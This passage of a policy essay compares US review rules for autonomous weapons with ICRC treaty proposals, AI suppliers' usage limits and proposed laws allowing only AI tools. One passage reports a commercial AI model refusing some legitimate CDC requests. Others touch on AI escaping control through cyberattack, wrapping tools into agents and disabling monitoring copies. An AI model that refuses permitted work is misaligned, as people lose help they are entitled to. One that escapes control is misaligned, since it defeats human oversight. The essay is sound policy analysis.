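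| Congress adds a stricter rule | Stays the same | Tightens | Stays the same until the company changes it |
| The department quietly breaks the limit | The company may never find out | The company may never find out | May block or reveal the use |
| The department changes supplier | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |

A flat refusal is the clearest option and the most expensive for the company. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the company cannot see how the customer uses its product, it must also rely on the customer's honesty for the refusal to work.

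Technical safeguards do not have that weakness, but they can block legitimate requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. Safeguards can also miss forbidden uses. For example, a model that lists the tanks in a photograph may have no way to detect whether the list will go to an officer or straight to an armed drone.

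A limit tied to the department's own policy is the easiest for the department to accept because it adds almost nothing to what that policy already forbids. It can still be useful, since a company could end its contract if the department broke its own rules. But it doesn't protect against the department changing those rules.

Suppliers would have more influence if several of them refused the same use. OpenAI says other leading AI companies generally share its red lines, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company for limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The department could respond by using open-source models or building its own, both of which NSPM-11 allows. Once the department can run a model on its own computers, the developer can do little in practice to enforce a limit. A shared refusal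 would therefore work best while the leading companies' models are much better than anything the department can run without them.

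## How prohibitions on autonomous weapons differ from review

An AI company's refusal covers only its own products, while a treaty could forbid a type of weapon no matter who supplied the software. Most countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect people in war and helps develop the law of war, has proposed one. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. The United States opposes binding rules and prefers guidelines.

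### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons almost exactly as the directive does, except that it also counts mines as a simple type. Its definition excludes software that only helps people choose targets, so a treaty based on it would have the same gap as the 2023 directive.

The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* includes draft treaty wording. Under its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, users would have to be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will work in normal use, especially what will trigger an attack, and to predict and limit its effects. The law of war already requires attackers to direct a weapon at a specific military target, and the ICRC compares using a weapon nobody can predict to firing blind. It worries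 most about software that keeps learning after launch and swarms that behave in ways nobody designed.

The ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off. It would also cover any weapon whose "target profile", the pattern its sensors are set to detect, represents a person. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to fire it. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

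The organization also has an ethical objection that better sensors would not remove. In its view, killing people by a machine process undermines the victim's dignity and the moral agency of the person using force.

Both bans would apply to developing, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive, by contrast, allows foreign sales that pass the government's existing checks, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control over the weapons.

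All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits:

- They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships, and not a hotel where troops are staying for a week.
- Users would have to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it makes.
- Users could activate a weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and stop it, as far as feasible. Otherwise it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

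The directive also requires limits on time and area, but the 2026 position's limit on civilians is much stricter. It is also stricter than the ICRC's 2024 wording, which asked users to avoid *concentrations* of civilians. Under the 2026 position, a commander could not send the drone that hunts T-72 tanks into an area with a single farm tractor, whereas the directive leaves the three officials to judge that risk.

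### A drone that hunts soldiers

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that searches a trench line for half an hour and attacks anyone it classifies as an enemy soldier, without a person confirming the target.

Under the 2023 directive, the Army would need both senior approvals, or a waiver, for the drone, because no exemption covers an autonomous weapon that targets people. At the first approval, officials would have to consider non-targets, including medics, the wounded and anyone surrendering. If the drone could not recognize a surrender, the lawyers conducting the legal review might reject it, or accept it only for narrow conditions, such as the first minutes of an assault on a trench from which soldiers are still firing.

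Under the ICRC proposal, the Army could not start developing the drone. The prohibition would apply even if tests showed that the drone recognized surrendering soldiers more reliably than human troops do.

Small changes to the weapon produce different answers:

| Weapon | 2023 directive | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a soldier whom an operator has picked | Exempt from senior review | Outside the proposal, because a person selects the target |
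| Drone that searches for soldiers | Needs two senior approvals or a waiver | Forbidden |
| Supervised gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base | Needs two senior approvals or a waiver | Forbidden, even with a supervisor |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Needs two senior approvals or a waiver | Legal if it is predictable and no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship | Exempt from senior review | Legal within the limits |

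Distinguishing autonomous weapons that target people from those that target objects is less humane than it sounds, because a drone that searches for tanks will kill their crews. The ICRC's legal reason for the distinction is that a tank usually remains a military target from launch to impact, whereas a person may not. This holds for the tank, but its crew could be trying to surrender. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice". That ban could cover some weapons aimed at vehicles, depending on how negotiators defined "in practice".

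### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Edwards reports that, by the count of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support a binding agreement and about a dozen oppose one.

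A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result would be a treaty. Their *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Because a weapon must be able to do all three, this definition stays close to the directive's. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A United Nations transcript records that the experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September.

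The Washington Post later reported that the United States and Russia had changed that version. In the last 15 hours of talks, their diplomats removed a requirement that weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way (Yu, 2026, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*). They also removed passages on ethics and on human review of AI-identified targets. A Chinese summary of the same report adds that each country brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

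According to the summary, the 2023 directive contains several rules similar to the deleted ones. This is true of reliability, one of the department's AI principles. It is less true of human review, because the directive requires human judgment but does not require anyone to check each target before a strike. Requiring that check would have ruled out the drones that search for tanks or soldiers. The United States seems to have objected to an international reliability rule that it already imposes on itself, perhaps because it can change its own rules whenever it likes.

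In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States argues that international law already provides a framework for governing warfare. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons, which is a good reason to put those requirements in writing.

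The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed a binding protocol earlier in the week, but on the last night the proposal became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30, the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

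Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both countries, but he attributes the final objections to Russia, so the United States may not have needed to use its veto. The work will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Washington therefore avoided a commitment to a treaty, though it got fewer years of talks than it wanted.

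Supporters of a prohibition could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Such a treaty would not need US or Russian consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

### The US alternative abroad

The US government had already offered other countries a voluntary code, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023, a few weeks after the new directive came out. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Governments that endorse it promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and keep the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no enforcement, so it resembles a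 looser, international version of the directive.

It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the declaration. Because the declaration is voluntary, a government can stop promoting it without formally withdrawing. The US preference in Geneva for guidelines fits the declaration's approach, but deleting the words on reliability does not fit its content well. The US had earlier proposed a voluntary code of conduct in the 2021 UN talks, but it won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

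### The flat limit on nuclear launch

The United States accepts a flat limit on autonomy in one field, nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review keeps a human in the loop for the president's nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements allows officials to approve an AI launch system if it performs well enough in tests.

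These prohibitions are only policy, though, and can be short-lived. The first version of the Political Declaration included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped it from the November 2023 revision. Biden's 2024 framework for AI in national security also prohibited removing the human from nuclear decisions, but President Trump cancelled the framework in June 2026.

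Congress has taken a step toward a legal limit. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This provision is a statement of policy and does not expressly ban anything.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A president with only minutes to decide might therefore rely on an AI system's advice and still comply with the ban.

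The nuclear limit shows that the US government can accept a rule that applies regardless of test results. It is weaker evidence that the government should accept one for drones, because the two cases differ in risk and military value. Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch would bring little military benefit and could cause a catastrophe, while a drone that can attack without a radio link would be useful in almost any modern war.

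### The case for each model

A prohibition is easier to apply when the forbidden feature is easy to identify. An engineer can tell from the specifications whether a drone is designed to search for people, without estimating how often it makes mistakes. Officials in a senior review have a harder job because they must decide how much risk is acceptable for a weapon their own department wants.

That advantage mostly disappears with the ban on unpredictable weapons. An expert told Defense One (2021) that if states adopted the ICRC's recommendations, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". For example, it is easier to measure the error rate of the tank-hunting drone's image-recognition software than to explain its individual mistakes. If users must be able to explain every result, the ban might cover most modern image recognition. If a measured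 error rate is enough, somebody must decide what rate is acceptable, and the directive leaves much the same question to its reviewers.

Prohibitions are also harder to abandon under pressure. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review with one signature. Countries can leave treaties too, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia. But they had to give six months' public notice, and a withdrawal from that treaty cannot take effect while the country is at war.

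Review has an advantage over prohibition when technology changes quickly. Future software might recognize surrender better than a frightened young soldier does, but a treaty ban would still forbid it until many governments agreed to change the text. Supporters of the ethical objection would want the ban to hold in that case, but for someone mainly concerned with how many people are wrongly killed, it would be a drawback. Review also requires realistic tests, which can expose faults in weapons that no ban would cover.

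Another argument for review is that it does not depend on what rivals do, since the United States can test its own drones whether or not Russia tests any. A country that obeys a ban could be at a disadvantage if its enemy cheats, and cheating would be hard to detect because a software update could remove the step where an operator confirms the target. The ICRC concedes that military powers' reluctance to give up mines before their adversaries do has hampered efforts to eliminate them. But it argues that bans have worked best when states adopted them before anyone used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. There may not be much time left to do this for autonomous weapons. A campaigner quoted in The Straits Times points to media reports that fully autonomous systems are already in use in Ukraine.

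Governments can use both prohibitions and reviews. The ICRC calls legal reviews essential but "not a substitute" for international limits, and Human Rights Watch thinks the directive's requirements could help if prohibitions accompanied them. A ban also needs some review, because somebody has to check whether a weapon falls under it. The Senate draft combines the two, with a flat rule for nuclear launch and senior review for other weapons.

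The Defense Department could do the same without a treaty by adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to the directive, with no waivers. This would be a sensible place to start, because surrender is hard to judge from sensor data. The Army would lose the drone that hunts soldiers and the gun that fires automatically at people near a base, but it could keep the tank-hunting drone and the Phalanx. Operators could still use drones to attack soldiers they had picked themselves. The main drawback would arise when jamming cuts the link before an operator can pick anyone, which is when commanders most want a drone that can select targets without an operator.

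## What the review model implies for commitments to build only AI tools

Unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons, a tool-only law would cover AI in general, so a government that passed one would have to decide what its military could still build. The easiest approach would be to borrow the directive's procedure and let named officials approve exceptions. If the government copied the whole directive, the law would permit some of the most agent-like systems a military could want, mainly because the directive leaves so much outside the review.

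### What the proposals ask for

Holden Karnofsky described an early version of the idea while deciding whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about superintelligent AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) pointed out that a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation of which action would best serve a goal. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it displays the best route it finds and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

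Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default and thought it would be much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that a tool AI would be hard to build and that it was not obvious developers would or should take this approach, according to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*.

Karnofsky, writing about software in general, said some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures are harder to arrange for military agents, when the developer is the government that would have to enforce them.

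Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turns the idea into a set of rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, worries most about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job. The protein-folding program AlphaFold is brilliant at one task and takes no actions. Aguirre would regulate a system more strictly the more of the three properties it has:

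| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits, with approval from national authorities |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves the safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
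| 4 | Any system above set limits on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

Most of this is permission through review. Tier 3 has checks at two stages, as the directive does. The outright prohibition applies only to the top tier, until countries agree to raise the limits. Aguirre also wants developers of tier 3 systems to be liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers are not at fault, and hopes that companies will then avoid building such systems until they can make them safe.

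Aguirre writes that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not", but he does not ask armies to give up AI. He criticizes the European Union's AI Act for exempting military AI, so he would presumably object to a blanket military exemption from his own rules.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a research program, rather than a law, to build a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates how likely an answer is to be true. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). In their view, dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have no goals and almost no affordances, so it would still have a second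 safeguard if the first failed.

The paper names military purposes as a reason someone might turn a safe system into an unguarded agent. It also lists decisions about human life in war among the cases that will need trustworthy AI. But Scientist AI and the other two proposals are not rules about weapons, so a legislator who adopted one would have to add rules for military use.

### A tool-only law with a defense clause

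Suppose Congress passes a law against building or running any AI system that takes a series of important actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. The Defense Department objects, so Congress adds a clause copied from the 2023 directive, with the same approvals, exemptions, exclusions and waiver. The analysis below of how that clause would work is inferred from the directive's wording.

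Copying the directive's exclusions into a tool-only law would cause a problem. The directive adds a review to a system in which the military may already build anything lawful, so a cyber program that falls outside the directive can go ahead. A tool-only law starts from a ban. If only the defense clause excludes cyber capabilities, the ban still covers them and the department loses all its cyber agents. If the whole law excludes them, neither the ban nor the review applies to them. The department would push for the second version, and could fairly argue that the directive's exclusions were never meant to forbid anything.

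Suppose officers order a cyber agent to keep an enemy's air defense network offline for a week. It finds weaknesses, writes attack code, moves between computers and changes its plan when the defenders respond. If it runs on a capable general-purpose model, it is strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. Yet the law would require no approval or tests. Other military policies would still govern the agent, as they do now, but a law meant to stop AI agents would add nothing to them. It is odd to regulate this agent most lightly, because Bengio and colleagues name cyberattack as one of the abilities that could help an AI escape human control.

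A model that ranks possible targets for an officer would not need the defense clause. It fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool, because it calculates and a person acts. But in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky thought that even a program that only predicts the results of different actions would be "enormously dangerous" if it were very capable, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program acting by itself. A tool-only law would not address the danger of such a person, who could be a criminal or a general.

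Software that directs 200 armed drones is harder to place. Assume that the department treats the software and the drones as one weapon. The result then depends on the job:

- If an officer names a column of tanks and the software decides which drone hits which tank, the system is semi-autonomous. It is exempt as long as the department does not intend to use it in an autonomous mode.
- If the software shoots down drones approaching a staffed base while an operator supervises, it is autonomous but still exempt.
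- If it searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds, it needs both approvals or a waiver.

The code could be almost the same in all three cases. Even in the first, the software could do a great deal by itself. CSIS expects armies to need systems that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including the route, the search and the method of attack. An exempt system could do most of that, provided an operator picked the targets. The directive sorts weapons by who makes one particular decision, which is reasonable but a poor measure of how much agency a system has.

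The largest gap is the directive's exclusion of autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. This exclusion makes sense in a weapons policy, but in a tool-only law it would let the department run a general agent that managed supplies for a whole war. It would also allow an agent that did AI research and helped to build its own successors, although Aguirre puts runaway self-improvement first among the things to prohibit.

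The defense clause would allow every system described here to go ahead, with senior approval needed only for the drones searching the valley. Without the clause, only the model that recommends targets would be legal.

### The case that review undermines the commitment

The directive's boundaries depend on intended use, which is one argument against applying its approach to AI in general. The intended use of a ship's gun is fairly easy to check against its design and training manual, but that of a general-purpose model reveals very little, because the developer cannot foresee most of the model's uses. Karnofsky noted that programmers can usually choose whether software displays its answer or acts on it. This makes tools easy to build, but also easy to turn into agents.

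Aguirre uses a stricter test. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can perform complex tasks with little human oversight or "can easily be made to" do so. The model that recommends targets might therefore already be autonomous if a short program could send its list straight to the drones. The drawback is that very few capable models might count as non-autonomous. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a highly general and capable AI that people cannot easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

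Tallinn had already described such a short program in his exchange with Karnofsky. He warned that someone could attach a "trivial 'master' program" to a system that only answers questions. The program would keep asking what to do next to reach some goal, and then do it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own design, Scientist AI. It would keep no memory between questions, but a user could supply one by feeding each result into the next question. They propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but this would help only while the operator left it running. A military with its own copy of the software could remove the block.

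The directive deals with this problem better than a general law could, because the department owns the weapons and can discipline anyone who modifies one without approval. Nobody has that kind of authority over everyone who uses a widely available model.

Another objection is that if the tool-only law referred to the directive "as amended", the department could widen the exception by rewriting the directive. CSIS welcomes the yearly reviews that the president ordered in June 2026 as a way to keep up with the technology. Under a tool-only law, the department would reconsider its own exception in each of these reviews.

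The last objection is economic. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets and armies both penalize a lack of agency. Part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if a drone strike takes 20 seconds to decide and a person uses 10 of them, better software can at most halve the time. To go faster, the army has to hurry the person or remove them.

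Drones controlled by people also require many staff. According to CSIS, a typical strike in Ukraine by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that wants thousands of drones in the air at once will struggle to find that many crews. Bengio and colleagues also expect military and economic competition to favor more autonomous AI.

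Gwern goes further and argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what data to learn from. This is a good argument that a tool-only law would reduce performance, but the law's supporters already accept some loss in exchange for safety.

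Much of the military demand is for narrow autonomy. A drone that has lost its radio link has to recognize a tank, but it doesn't have to write software or negotiate. Programs that coordinate whole forces are more worrying, because combining intelligence, planning missions and assigning weapons takes much broader abilities. If the department paid companies to make general models good at this, the companies could probably sell the same planning skills to civilian customers. That spillover is a guess, but it is the most likely way for a military exception to weaken a civilian ban.

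### The case for carrying review over

Supporters of review can reply that an autonomous weapon can still be narrow. The Phalanx gun can shoot down missiles by itself, but it cannot do anything else. A drone that hunts tanks would probably fall into Aguirre's tier 2 if it recognized tanks as well as an expert does, since it would be strong in autonomy and intelligence but not in generality. Aguirre's scheme would require audits and a safety case for the drone but would not forbid it. Bengio and colleagues also think narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, though they warn that several such systems could collude.

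This reply succeeds against a limit on general agents but fails against Karnofsky's simpler distinction, because the drone carries out the action it has calculated. It also does not make the directive a suitable model, because the directive has no test for generality. The three officials would apply the same conditions to a drone running on a general-purpose agent as to one running on simple image-recognition software.

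A narrow weapon can also be inhumane. A drone that searches a trench for soldiers could be as narrow as one that searches a valley for tanks. A tool-only law aimed at general agents would permit both, so it could not replace rules on what weapons may attack.

Review also has a practical advantage, because a promise to build only tools does not by itself settle who checks, what they check or what happens when a system changes. The directive names approvers, requires tests and sets rules for stopping an attack. A tool-only law would need a similar procedure, because somebody would have to decide whether each new system was a tool.

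However, the directive's version has weaknesses that matter more for general AI. The department reviews its own weapons and does not publish the results, and the directive sets no figure for acceptable risk. Aguirre wants developers to state the probability that a system will go outside its limits and to justify that figure, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. Engineers could estimate this probability for narrow software from tests, but it is hard to see how they could do so with current methods for a general agent that can try things nobody thought to test.

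A more political reply is that a ban the military rejects may bind nobody. Aguirre observes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted. He cites cloned or genetically engineered soldiers as something militaries could probably have developed but chose not to. Bengio and colleagues similarly think regulations and treaties can reduce the risk of dangerous agents but cannot remove it. A law with a defense clause might pass where a stricter one would fail, and it would still bind every civilian developer.

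This justifies some exception, but not one as wide as the directive's. The US government has already accepted a flat limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions, so it does not reject every prohibition. It most clearly needs autonomy to keep weapons working when an enemy jams them, and narrow systems can do that. Congress could allow those systems and still forbid general agents.

### Choices for anyone drafting such a law

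The most important choice is what stays forbidden whatever the tests show. Aguirre advises making prohibitions as crisp as possible, so he bases his on computing power. He would ban any system that took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second. This kind of limit suits a defense clause because most weapons software needs far less computing power. AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, a general model. Congress could probably apply the limit to the military without affecting the Phalanx or the drone that hunts for tanks.

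The limit would need regular cuts to stay useful. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could match a system at the limit with about one percent of the computing power (2.5^5 is roughly 98). The law should therefore also ban some systems based on what they do. Aguirre's candidates include AI that copies itself, improves itself without human involvement or is designed to escape confinement. These bans should allow no waivers, because a government rushing to beat a rival is the most likely to request one.

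The law needs to cover cyber agents. Aguirre would apply extra scrutiny to some especially risky uses, such as an expert system for virology, even when the AI is narrow and takes no actions. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks. Congress could still allow a narrow program that blocks known attacks on military networks, because a person might be too slow to respond. The department would object that rivals will use general cyber agents and that outside reviewers could leak secrets. The second objection is easier to meet, by using reviewers with security clearances.

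Someone outside the organization that wants the system should have to sign off on any exception. For the military, this could be the head of a small independent office who does not answer to the Secretary. Outside approval would slow some programs down, so the law could require it only for systems that are strong in at least two of Aguirre's properties. The law should also set out the defense clause in its own text, so that a new version of the directive would not change the clause.

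Waivers need an end date, and the waiver in the U.S. Department of Defense directive has none, although the department must now notify Congress of each waiver it grants. A tool-only law could make every waiver lapse after six months unless the same officials renewed it and told Congress why. For models in data centers, Aguirre describes chips that would run only with regular permission from an outside authority, and that permission could require several parties to agree. If those parties did nothing, the permission would run out and the model would stop. A military would be reluctant to rely on such chips in a war, but it might accept them for research.

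The table compares the copied clause with a version that includes these changes and Aguirre's test of what a system can easily be made to do.

| System | Clause copied from the directive | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose cyber agent | Outside the law | Forbidden |
| Narrow program that blocks known cyberattacks | Outside the law | Allowed after review |
| Model that recommends targets | Allowed as a tool | Allowed, but needs review if a short program could turn it into an agent |
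| Narrow software that searches for tanks | Two approvals or a waiver | Two approvals and an outside signature, or a waiver that expires |
| The same search run by a general-purpose agent | Two approvals or a waiver | Forbidden |
| General agent that does AI research for the military | Outside the law | Forbidden |

The department would probably resist the ban on general cyber agents more than any other part of the law. If Congress had to compromise to pass the law, it would do better to speed up reviews of narrow weapons than to allow general agents. Separate weapons rules can deal with a badly designed drone, but preventing general agents is the main purpose of a tool-only law.
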